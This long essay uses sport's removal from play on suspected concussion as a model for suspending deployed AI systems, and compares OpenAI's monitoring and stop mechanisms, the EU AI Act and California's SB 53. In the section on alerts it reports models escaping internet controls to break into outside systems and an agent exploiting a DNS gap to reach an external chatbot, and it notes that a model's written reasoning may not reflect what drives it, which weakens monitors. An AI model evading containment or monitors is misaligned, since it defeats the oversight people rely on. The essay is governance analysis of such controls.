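# Removal from play after a suspected concussion as a model for suspending deployed AI systems

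## How sport removes a player on suspicion of concussion

In some sports a player must leave the field as soon as someone suspects a concussion, even before a diagnosis. The player has no say in the removal and can return only after a separate medical decision. The National Football League (NFL), the professional league of American football, has a long and detailed rule of this kind. The Canadian province of Ontario has a simpler one for amateur sport, in a statute called Rowan's Law.

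The arrangement is a possible model for AI governance. A company that sells access to an AI model has reasons to keep it running when something looks wrong, much as a football club has reasons to keep its quarterback on the field. A comparable rule would let someone outside the company's commercial chain suspend a deployed AI system, meaning one already used by customers, the public or the company's own staff. The suspension would follow a defined warning sign, before anyone had worked out the cause. How much of the sports rule could carry over depends on its details.

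### Why doctors act before they know

The NFL (2022) defines a concussion in its game protocol as a traumatic brain injury caused by mechanical force. The cause can be a blow to the head or a blow elsewhere on the body that jolts the head. The impairment usually comes on fast and clears by itself. It is mostly a disturbance in brain function, with no damage visible on a standard scan. Many concussed players never lose consciousness.

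Doctors have no instrument that can settle at the sideline whether a player has a concussion. In *Here's how the NFL's concussion protocol really works* (Boston Globe, 2018), Allen Sills, a neurosurgeon and the NFL's chief medical officer, says that there is no blood test for concussion and that doctors must rely on the player to describe his symptoms. These descriptions are unreliable because concussion can cause confusion, amnesia and slowed thinking, which can impair the judgement a player needs to report it. A player who feels well also usually wants to stay in the game.

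Concussions are harder to detect because signs can take minutes or hours to develop, sometimes longer. In November 2026 the Cleveland Browns placed their quarterback in the concussion protocol after he developed symptoms on a Monday night, following a helmet-to-helmet hit in the first quarter, as Florio (2026) reported in *Browns announce Deshaun Watson is in concussion protocol*. The NFL also warns its doctors that a player can match his own healthy scores on the full examination and still have a concussion. Such misses seem to be uncommon. The NFL Physicians Society's *2018 NFL Concussion Protocol* (2018), a set of training slides, reports that 6 of 488 players in 2017 were diagnosed after a proper examination had cleared them. The true number may be higher, because the count includes only concussions that somebody eventually noticed.

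Playing on with a concussion is dangerous because the player may take another blow. Someone with blurred vision, poor balance and slow reactions is less able to avoid one, and physicians believe that a brain still recovering from one injury is more vulnerable to a second. The worst outcome is second impact syndrome, a rapid and often fatal swelling of the brain. It is rare, its known victims are mostly young, and some specialists dispute how much of the swelling the second blow causes.

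Better-known evidence concerns whole careers. At least one in four NFL players has chronic traumatic encephalopathy (CTE) at death, according to a study covered in PBS News' *New study reveals widespread signs of brain trauma among former NFL players* (2026). Researchers think years of head trauma cause this brain disease, which only an autopsy can confirm. The finding is a good reason to reduce blows to the head overall, but it does not measure the harm of finishing a game with a concussion, which is the harm a removal rule addresses most directly.

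The case for acting on suspicion is therefore that leaving a concussed player in may cause an injury nobody can undo, while removing a healthy player deprives his team of him for a few minutes. Even a short absence can hurt the team. In September 2026 the Philadelphia Eagles were close to the Chicago Bears' goal line when their quarterback had to leave for a concussion check. His backup threw an interception, which ended the drive without points, and the Eagles lost the game. Smith (2026) reported in *Jalen Hurts* that the quarterback said afterwards he had felt fine and wished the check had gone faster.

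### From the hit to the locker room

The protocol starts before the season, when every player takes a neurological examination and a set of cognitive tests while healthy. Doctors compare his results after a hit with this baseline. An hour before each kickoff, the medical staff of both clubs meet the referee and the independent personnel. They check the radios, review the procedure for stopping play, and agree who will confirm to the observers upstairs that an examination has taken place.

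Some of those observers are spotters, certified athletic trainers who watch the game live and on replay from a stadium booth. One is assigned to each club. An unaffiliated neurotrauma consultant, a doctor with experience of acute head injuries and no ties to either club, sits with them. Another consultant works on each sideline.

The process starts if the player shows or reports a sign or symptom, or if a trainer, club doctor, spotter, consultant, coach, teammate or game official raises a concern. Visible signs include getting up slowly after a hit to the head, stumbling, a blank look, clutching the head, and a change in behaviour such as unusual aggression or quiet. The player must then go to the sideline at once, or receive care where he lies, and the staff take away his helmet so that he cannot return to the game before the examination ends.

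If the people on the sideline miss the sign, a spotter or the consultant in the booth radios the club's doctor and the sideline consultant. The club's staff must report back once they have examined the player. If he seems likely to stay in the game without medical attention, or returns before the staff report back, the spotter must call a medical time-out. The side judge, an on-field official, then stops play and stays with the player until the medical staff lead him off.

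The league has tried to keep teams from gaining a tactical advantage from this stoppage. The game clock and play clock stop, and coaches may not talk to players over the headset or step onto the field. The player must sit out at least one play. His team may send on a substitute, the opponent may make a matching change, and neither team is charged a time-out. Spotters rarely use this power. The NFL Physicians Society counted six medical time-outs in 2017, including one in preseason.

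Four findings end a player's day without further judgement, and the NFL calls them "no-go" signs:

- loss of consciousness, including a seizure on impact or the "fencing posture", in which the arms stiffen after a blow
- ataxia, meaning abnormal balance, coordination or speech
- confusion
- amnesia

A player who shows or reports any of these counts as concussed and may not practise or play again that day, even if a later test is normal. The league has replaced clinical judgement with a rule here, although a doctor may still have to judge whether the player was, for example, confused.

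Every other suspicion leads to the sideline check, held in a closed tent. The club's doctor and the sideline consultant look for the no-go signs, ask the player what happened before, during and after the hit, and go through the symptoms. They ask the Maddocks questions, a short set about the player's current situation, such as which half it is and whether the team won its last game. They watch the video with the consultant in the booth. They also examine the player's neck, speech, gait, coordination, balance, eye movements and pupils. According to the Boston Globe, the check usually takes up to five minutes. If everything is normal, the player may go back in.

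If any part is positive, inconclusive or suspicious, the player goes to the locker room for a longer examination, which the league adapted from an international standard test called the Sport Concussion Assessment Tool. According to the Globe, this examination takes ten to fifteen minutes and includes a checklist of 22 symptoms, word lists to remember, strings of digits to recite backwards, a balance test, and a second attempt at the words after a delay. The American Academy of Family Physicians, in *Concussion in Sport*, says the newest version of the tool takes ten minutes or more and should preferably be done in a quiet place. A football field is too noisy for this and the breaks between plays are too short, so doctors have to remove the player to examine him properly.

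A player who passes the check still stays out if any doubt remains. A player diagnosed with a concussion stays in the locker room under observation, does not drive that day, and does not speak to the press until doctors clear him. Everyone who had any check, including those who passed, has another the next day.

In 2017, doctors carried out 633 game-day evaluations, according to the NFL Physicians Society, and returned about 60 percent of the players to the game. The league accepts that most suspicions will not be confirmed so that it can keep the threshold for evaluation low. Only 46 percent of the evaluations involved any report by the player himself, so in more than half the suspicion came entirely from other people.

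### The way back after a diagnosis

A concussed player works through five phases with no fixed timetable. He starts with rest and everyday activity, which may include ten minutes on a stationary bicycle. He then moves to harder aerobic exercise, then to football-specific exercise with up to thirty minutes of team practice, and then to full non-contact drills. He advances only if he tolerates the current phase, and he returns to the previous one if the activity brings back signs or symptoms. Before any contact, his cognitive test results must return to baseline, or the club's doctor must find another cause for the shortfall.

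The last phase is full practice with contact. If the player completes it without symptoms, the club's doctor may clear him. An independent neurological consultant, a doctor with no affiliation to any NFL club, then examines him and has access to the game-day reports, the test results and the video of the injury. He can play again only if the consultant agrees that the concussion has resolved.

### What each doctor decides

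On game day, the club's head physician, or another club doctor with that responsibility, decides whether the player has a concussion and whether he returns to the game. An unaffiliated neurotrauma consultant attends the examination and may ask questions and run their own tests. The club's doctor must speak with the consultant before making either decision. If they disagree, the consultant gets a chance to explain why in private before the club's doctor decides.

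Published accounts are unclear about who decides whether a player returns. According to the Boston Globe's summary, both doctors agree "without hesitancy" before a player returns. *Concussion Checklist and More Updates from the NFL*, an article in the magazine AANS Neurosurgeon, describes the consultant as "jointly making the decision", but then adds that the final decision belongs to the head team physician. The NFL Physicians Society tells its members to follow the more conservative recommendation when they disagree. Doctors who take that advice give the consultant something close to a veto over returns, although the protocol itself contains no such veto on game day.

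The consultant has more power at the start of the process than at the end. If the consultant raises a concern, the player must leave the field for a full sideline check. If a neutral observer on the sideline sees a no-go sign, the player is out for the day, and the club's doctor has no return decision to make. Without a no-go sign, an outside doctor can require an examination but cannot dictate its result. An outside doctor can veto a player's clearance only days later, when the independent neurological consultant must confirm it. Kadlick, explaining the return policy for Sports Illustrated, likewise places the decision within the club physician's judgement.

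### How the NFL's rule grew

Writers date the NFL's first concussion protocol to 2009, 2011 or 2013, and each date marks something different. A 2007 policy barred a player from returning to a game if the club's medical staff determined that he had lost consciousness. In December 2009, the league extended the same-day ban to players with other signs, including confusion, memory gaps, persistent dizziness and a new, lasting headache (ABC News, *NFL Institutes New Concussion Policy*). The league called this a statement on return to play in its release, which the New Orleans Saints posted as *NFL Adopts Stricter Statement on Return-to-Play Following Concussions*. The statement is probably what the Boston Globe means by a protocol "first introduced in 2009". Around the same time, the NFL began requiring both the team doctor and an independent neurologist or neurosurgeon to clear a concussed player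 before he returned.

The NFL dates the development of its game-day procedure to 2011 on its web page *Concussion Protocol & Return-to-Participation Protocol*. The formal document dates from July 2013, when the league's Head, Neck and Spine Committee, its panel of medical advisers, issued the "initial" set of protocols that the 2022 text replaces.

The NFL introduced spotters in response to one missed concussion. On 8 December 2011 the Cleveland quarterback Colt McCoy took a helmet-to-helmet hit and went back into the game without a concussion test. The club said that its trainers were busy with other players and had not seen the hit, according to the NFL's *AT Spotters*. Doctors diagnosed a concussion after the game. Two weeks later the NFL announced that an athletic trainer would watch every game from a booth, starting that week. These first spotters could pass information to the medical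 staff, but they could not diagnose a player or order him off, as The National noted in *NFL re-evaluates concussion policy*. Some accounts date the scheme to 2012, its first full season.

The NFL added the unaffiliated consultants in 2013, one on each sideline. In 2015 it gave spotters the power to stop a game. According to the league, they first used it for a Pittsburgh cornerback, who returned to finish the game after doctors examined and cleared him. The league added a second spotter in 2016. For 2018 it put a third consultant in the booth, after the Houston quarterback Tom Savage passed a sideline test and later showed symptoms.

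The wording of the no-go list has changed too. An earlier version, in the NFL's collective agreement with its players, listed "gross motor instability" and let club staff disregard the sign if they traced the unsteadiness to an orthopaedic injury. In October 2022, after a review of how the Miami quarterback Tua Tagovailoa had re-entered a game, the league and the players' union made ataxia a no-go sign, CNN reported. The NFL has since listed an edition of the protocol dated 1 September 2024. The notable safety change for the 2026 season concerns discipline, which will focus on the techniques most likely to injure, according to a joint statement by the league and the players' union (NFLPA, 2026). That may reduce the number of dangerous hits, but it does not change what happens to a player after one.

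Most of these changes added observers or gave them more power to interrupt the game. The club's doctor still made the diagnosis and decided whether the player could return under both the collective agreement and the 2022 text.

### Rowan's Law

Rowan Stringer, a 17-year-old from Ottawa, died in May 2013 after head injuries in more than one school rugby match within about a week. After a coroner's inquest and the work of an advisory committee, Ontario passed *Rowan's Law (Concussion Safety), 2018* (Government of Ontario, 2018). The act is provincial and places no duties on sport organisations in other provinces, though people sometimes call it Canada's concussion law.

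The act leaves most of the detail to the Government of Ontario's *Ontario Regulation 161/19* (2019). Together they cover organisations that train athletes, run practices or hold competitions in any of 65 amateur sports, from rugby and ice hockey to curling and sailing. They apply only if at least one participant is under 26, except at universities and colleges, where age does not matter. They exclude basic skills programmes and casual play with no coaches, fixed teams or standings.

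Schools fall outside them as well, so the act does not directly govern a school team like Stringer's. School boards follow a separate policy from the provincial education ministry. The ministry brought it into line with the act, effective January 2020, according to *Rowan's Law*, the Government of Ontario's guidance page for organisations.

Each organisation must have a written removal protocol and name at least one "designated person" to carry it out. This person must remove an athlete from training, practice or competition immediately if the organisation learns that the athlete has, or may have, a concussion. The duty applies whatever the cause, so a hockey club must remove a player if it hears that he may have a concussion from a bicycle fall. The designated person must call an ambulance if that seems necessary, tell the parents of an athlete under 18, and explain that the athlete needs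 a medical assessment before returning. The organisation must keep a record of every removal.

Unlike the NFL's sideline doctors, the person who makes this decision need not be a clinician. The law sets no minimum qualification, as the Coaches Association of Ontario's *FAQ* explains, and the designated person does not make a diagnosis. The organisation may choose anyone who has read the province's approved material on concussion within the past year, including the team's own coach.

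Athletes, coaches, team trainers and the parents of younger athletes all sign a code of conduct that commits them to reporting suspected concussions, including their own. The province recommends but does not require a separate concussion spotter at every game and practice in higher-risk sports.

Only a physician or a nurse practitioner can clear the athlete to return. If the clinician finds no concussion and gives clearance, the athlete may return immediately. For an athlete diagnosed with a concussion, the Government of Ontario's *Sample Removal-From-Sport & Return-to-Sport Protocols for Sport Organizations* (2025) sets out six graduated steps, from a day or two of relative rest to full competition. Medical clearance comes after the third step, before the athlete trains with others at full intensity. If symptoms return after clearance, the athlete goes back to step three and sees the clinician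 again.

The clearance process has a weakness because the athlete or a parent brings the confirmation, and the designated person may rely on it without checking with the clinic.

The act dates from 2018, but its duties took effect in stages. The duties to read the awareness material and sign the code of conduct took effect on 1 July 2019, and the duty to have removal and return protocols did not take effect until 1 January 2022. Any study of whether the law changed behaviour has to account for these dates, because the law focused on education before it required protocols.

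### The six parts of a removal rule

The NFL and Ontario rules each need six parts: a sign that triggers the rule, an observer to notice the sign, a decision-maker with the authority to act on it, a default for cases of doubt, a test for return, and a penalty for those who ignore the rule. The two rules provide these parts differently, and Ontario's lacks one of them.

| Part | NFL protocol | Rowan's Law |
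|---|---|---|
| Sign | Any listed sign or symptom, or a concern from a listed person; four no-go signs end the day | Suspicion of a concussion; the act and regulation list no signs |
| Observer | Spotters, consultants, medical staff, officials, coaches, teammates, the player | Everyone who signs the code of conduct; a spotter is optional |
| Decision-maker | Any listed person can trigger removal; the club's doctor diagnoses | The designated person |
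| Default in doubt | The player stays out | The athlete stays out |
| Return test | Same day: an examination, with the club's doctor deciding. After a diagnosis: five phases and an independent doctor's agreement | Clearance by a physician or nurse practitioner, with graduated steps after a diagnosis |
| Penalty | League discipline for the club | None |

The NFL's collective bargaining agreement makes the concussion protocol mandatory and provides for reviews of possible breaches, which can lead to a fine for the club. Rowan's Law has no enforcement or monitoring provisions, as the Coaches Association of Ontario tells its members.

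The parts of a removal rule also depend on one another. Ontario can let someone without medical training remove an athlete because that person decides only whether the athlete comes off. A clinician decides the rest, usually on another day. The NFL lets most removed players return within the same game, which it can do because it pays for doctors, video and a private tent at every stadium. A league that copied the quick return without the doctors would have a much weaker rule, even if it used the same list of signs.

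## The stop rules already written for AI systems

Removing a football player takes one person off the field. An AI model can serve millions of people at once, so anyone writing a removal rule for AI has to choose the unit of suspension: one session, one customer, one capability, or the whole model.

### What gets switched off

Most customers don't have a copy of the model they use. They send requests over the internet to computers that the developer or a cloud company runs, and those computers generate the answers, which engineers call inference. Whoever controls the computers can refuse to run the model for one user or for everybody.

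The narrowest stop blocks a single request or ends a single session. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists automatic blocking of unsafe requests as a possible safeguard. It also lists bans on users and organisations that break the company's rules, along with identity checks, since a ban works only if the customer cannot come back under another name.

A stop on one capability leaves the model running but removes, for example, its internet access or its ability to execute code. The developer can also keep the capability available to a few vetted customers. OpenAI does this with its strongest cyber-defence functions through a programme called Daybreak, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Withdrawing the whole model is the broadest stop, since it cuts off every harmless user along with the dangerous ones.

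What to suspend depends on where the fault lies. If one customer is using a sound model to plan an attack, banning that customer may be enough. If the model itself has learned to get round its restrictions, closing one session leaves the same faulty model running in all the others. When the warning sign appears, nobody may know which has happened. A rule for suspending on suspicion therefore has to specify in advance what will be suspended, or at least who decides.

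None of these stops works once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Anyone who downloads them can copy them, retrain the model and run it on their own machines. The developer can take down the download page and ask hosting companies to drop the model, but it cannot shut down private copies. A government could ban further use but could not prevent it. A stop can therefore fully work only before release. Under OpenAI's framework, releasing weights is a change that can call for a fresh safety assessment, in which testers may retrain the model as an attacker would.

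### OpenAI's capability thresholds

OpenAI's framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harms: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or halt.

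A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. In cybersecurity, such a model could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI has committed not to deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

The Critical threshold marks an unprecedented route to severe harm. In cybersecurity, a model reaches it if, equipped with tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks from only a general goal. OpenAI then commits to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Under that wording, the halt could end once OpenAI has written the standard down, although the framework separately requires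 working safeguards during development.

Before a release, staff run automated tests with pass marks set in advance and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI's own leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper tests. It weighs all the evidence, so a test score alone does not decide the matter. It then examines the planned safeguards and makes a recommendation.

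The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and may decide without consulting them. The board can reverse the decision. Outside experts may supply tests and opinions but have no vote.

In September 2026, OpenAI classified a model as Critical for the first time. *Path to Astra* announced that the model, Astra, met the cybersecurity threshold and would need stronger safeguards for release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with Californian and European law, reports that OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. The NFL takes a similar precaution with players who may have a concussion, but it removes them from play, whereas OpenAI adds safeguards to the model.

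These thresholds resemble a preseason medical exam more than a check after a hit. They measure what a model could do, mostly before anyone outside the company uses it. The halt at Critical is a pause in training, so customers don't lose access to anything. If evidence emerges that a released model's safeguards are failing, OpenAI commits to validating the evidence and reviewing the safeguards, but not to withdrawing the model during the review.

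### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a new rule that comes closer to removal on suspicion than anything else the company has published.

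Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, its written reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The investigators check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern.

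If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams with a highest-priority alert. They have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

As in sport, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to continue. Staff do not have to work out what the model was doing, or why, before they stop it. But the AI activity may continue during the examination, whereas a player is taken off first. Even if OpenAI meets both targets, an hour can pass between the first concern and the pause. "Expected to" is also weaker than "must", though Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the procedure as calling for an immediate pause.

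The alert's reliability depends on the monitoring behind it. The investigators rely partly on the model's written reasoning, and researchers, including some at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, have found that such reasoning does not always reflect what drives a model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make concealment less likely. The monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20 percent of what the monitored activity uses.

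In the September after OpenAI announced the rule, a case showed that stopping a system could still be slow. An agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, was doing a training exercise that involved searching for information. It used a gap in the environment's DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reported that the monitors caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only about two and a half hours after that.

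If the alert had the highest priority, the staff overran their time limit by about two hours. Hesitation may not explain all of the delay, because the company's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

### Thirty-five seconds to carry out a stop

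In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a faster off switch, a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop.

According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The next time the job requests output from the model, the inference engine checks its permission and rejects the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds, which OpenAI is trying to eliminate, comes from a cache of earlier permission checks. Because the shared engine blocks the job, researchers do not have to build a stop function into every program they write.

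If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the engine by default refuses all requests from the jobs it protects. By November, OpenAI had applied this default to all research on its most advanced models and was extending it to other research.

If OpenAI's monitors detect that a research model has reached the internet, the system pages the security staff and halts the job without waiting for a human decision. This is the OpenAI rule closest to the NFL's no-go signs, because the company chose both the observable event and its fixed consequence in advance.

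The 35 seconds cover only the execution of an order, after a person or monitor has noticed the problem and decided to act. A faster switch would have shortened only the part of the September delay that the old switch caused.

### Why customers' products have looser rules

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and release to customers. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. During internal deployment, staff use the model outside that isolation, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI still monitors all use of its most advanced models then, but depends more on the model behaving well. After release, it adds investigations that search across customer accounts for misuse.

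The strictest stop rules cover research. Control Room handles only research jobs. The 30-minute rule came with monitoring for training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. While Astra was unreleased, OpenAI extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. That would have included staff using Astra in their work, which is a form of deployment.

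OpenAI told reporters that it has separate ways to take a model down and handle emergencies in the services customers use, according to 凤凰网. Its published frameworks do not attach a similar time limit or automatic trigger to them. The *Frontier Governance Framework* commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. After release, its response teams investigate incidents and contain them "if necessary", but under this procedure no event automatically takes a released model out of use.

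OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* gives reasons for this difference. Models in development may not have completed their safety training. Research can also involve far larger groups of agents than customers use, including 10,000 that worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and staff do not review each agent's every action. These are good reasons to control research tightly, but a stop rule is still needed after release, when people use the model for a much wider range of tasks and some of them want it to cause harm.

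### How firm the industry's promises are

By December 2025, twelve developers had published safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found conditions for halting deployment plans in nine of them and for halting development plans in eight. METR counts developers that commit to stop if dangerous capabilities arrive before adequate safeguards. The count doesn't measure how firm each commitment is.

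In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the same twelve developers on 65 criteria drawn from established risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover identifying, analysing, treating and governing risks. A developer could score from 0 percent on a criterion, for no mention, to 100 percent, for the highest possible standard. One researcher gave the initial scores for the first three groups and another for governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

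The overall scores were low. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came first with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18. A developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54, three times the median.

Stelling and colleagues scored documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. They also deliberately chose a demanding standard for a young industry. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third among the twelve. The scores predate the 2026 changes at OpenAI and the new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

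One criterion bears directly on a stop rule. It asks whether the developer has a clear policy to put development on hold if it cannot achieve the required safeguards, until it has controls that do. No developer scored more than 50 percent, and eight of the twelve scored 25 or less. The four at the top each had a different weakness:

- OpenAI commits to halting development at Critical but does not address de-deployment, meaning the withdrawal of a model already in use.
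- Anthropic promises to pause training if a stronger model outruns its safeguards, and it would withdraw a released model only when other measures had failed. Its wording on whether to deploy a model in the first place is softer.
- Meta commits to stopping development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a danger that other tools already pose may not count.
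- xAI says only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system, and only if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

The most common gap is the lack of a trigger fixed in advance. No developer scored above 10 percent for setting measurable limits on how often its safeguards against misuse may fail, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its restrictions). Most define dangerous ability with phrases like "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift is meaningful. Most also use wording such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause, and do not make clear who makes the final decision.

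Stelling and colleagues accept that such discretion may be practical while the science is uncertain. A badly chosen numerical threshold could stop safe models or let dangerous ones through. But without agreed signs like those on the NFL's no-go list, an employee or regulator who thinks a system should be stopped has nothing to cite.

### The EU's duties to suspend and recall

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties that a developer cannot rewrite. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its work. The two duties most like a removal rule apply to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of regulated products and systems for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. A general chatbot does not count as high-risk merely because it is powerful.

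Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act covers deployers, such as an employer using a hiring system. If the employer has reason to consider that the system, used according to its instructions, may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use, even if it has not found the cause. It must also tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.

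This is close to the designated person's duty under Rowan's Law. The deployer earns nothing from the developer's sales, though it may lose money by going without the system. However, the deployer suspends only its own use, and every other employer with the same system can keep using it until the provider or an authority acts.

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to consider that its system breaches the act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". Withdrawal, as the act uses the term, keeps a system from reaching new users, while recall takes back or disables systems that deployers already have. If the provider becomes aware that the system presents a risk, it must also immediately investigate the causes and inform the authorities. Suspicion of a breach is again enough to trigger the duty to act, but the party that sells the system chooses the remedy,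 and a correction may be enough. A national authority can order a withdrawal or recall under Article 79, normally after it has evaluated the system and found a breach.

Articles 20 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones that to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, and to August 2028 for systems in regulated products. On that timetable, neither duty applies yet.

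The large models behind chatbots come under separate rules for general-purpose AI. Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall such a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may first open a dialogue with the provider, and can make binding any commitments the provider offers. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026.

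Article 93 gives the Commission, an outside body, power over the whole model, which no developer's framework does. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a suspected risk. But the Commission is not required to act on any particular sign, meet a deadline, or withdraw a model when in doubt.

Developers can sign the Code of Practice to demonstrate that they comply with the act. METR notes that signatories must define measurable tiers of risk in advance, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Like OpenAI's thresholds, these tiers mark levels of danger at which a developer must have suitable safeguards, not events that end a model's use.

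### What California requires after an incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

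The law defines four kinds of incident. Three of them involve harm that has already happened:

- death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights, or from their theft or alteration
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model

The fourth is closer to a warning sign. It covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Even then, the law requires a report but doesn't require the developer to suspend the model.

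SB 53 gives nobody the power to order the suspension of an AI system. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and the state's attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A court might still order a suspension under another law.

The law may still make a developer's own stop rule enforceable. If a company's published framework commits it to halting in a defined situation and the company carries on, the attorney general could treat this as a violation, though Stelling and colleagues caution that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A violation would be much harder to show if the company had promised only to "consider" a halt, which gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague.

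### The rules against the six parts

Every part of the sports rule appears somewhere in these documents, but no single rule combines a warning sign fixed in advance with an outside decision-maker. Only employees apply OpenAI's research rule, which has the clearest sign and default. Article 93 has the clearest outside decision-maker, but it doesn't specify a sign in advance. The test for return is the least developed part.

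| Part | OpenAI's capability thresholds | OpenAI's 30-minute rule | EU AI Act: high-risk systems | EU AI Act: general-purpose models | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | High or Critical ability | Likely breach of a critical security boundary | Reason to suspect a risk or a breach of the act | None fixed | Four kinds of incident, three of them after harm |
| Observer | OpenAI's testers | Automated monitors | Deployer, provider and national authorities | Commission and scientific panel | Developer |
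| Decision-maker | Chief executive or a designee; the board can reverse | Safety, security and research teams | Deployer for its own use; provider or national authority for the system | Commission | Nobody can order a stop |
| Default in doubt | Treat the threshold as crossed | Pause after 30 minutes | Deployer suspends use | None | None |
| Return test | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk | None published | Compliance with the act; no separate test for deployers | None fixed | None |
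| Penalty | Internal corrective action; possibly a fine under SB 53 | None published | Fines | Fines of up to 3 percent of turnover or 15 million euros | Up to 1 million dollars per violation |

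## Four views on who should be able to stop a deployed AI system

Some people want to let an outsider stop a deployed AI system when signs specified in advance appear. Others would leave the decision to the developer. A third group would accept a stop only if it also bound rival companies, and a fourth wants no such rules. Much of the argument dates from June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and the months that followed. Most participants were arguing about pauses in training, so their reasons do not always apply to a model that customers already use.

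### An outsider should decide, on signs fixed in advance

A company that needs to release quickly and keep its customers is badly placed to judge whether its own product is too dangerous to sell. Connor Leahy, who runs the US branch of the campaign group ControlAI, said in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that every sport separates the referee from the players, and that regulation should never come from industry.

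However, referees mostly punish fouls, whereas a player removed for a suspected concussion isn't being punished. A similar rule could suspend an AI system without accusing its developer of anything, which might make the developer less inclined to fight the suspension.

Anthropic, one of the largest developers, also wants an outsider to have this power. On 10 June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that government should be able to "block or deter" a model's deployment if outside assessors help show that its risks are unacceptable. He would limit the power to four dangers (biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research and development) and add protections against political favouritism, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous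 AI* (2026) noted that the company's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its Advanced AI Framework. Large developers would test their models for the four dangers, publish the results, and give an evaluator with no financial interest in the company access to its most capable models. A government agency would read the reports. Under one option, it could act only if it found one of four violations:

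- the developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer or the evaluator had found that the models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards

The agency could then seek a fine or a ban on releasing further models. In extreme cases it could require the developer to restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also lists ways to keep the agency from abusing this power. The agency might have to go to court for every remedy, except when a catastrophe was imminent. An order could then take effect at once, but it would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Developers of equally capable models would face the same standards. Anthropic presents all of this as options for lawmakers and says they could begin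 with something lighter.

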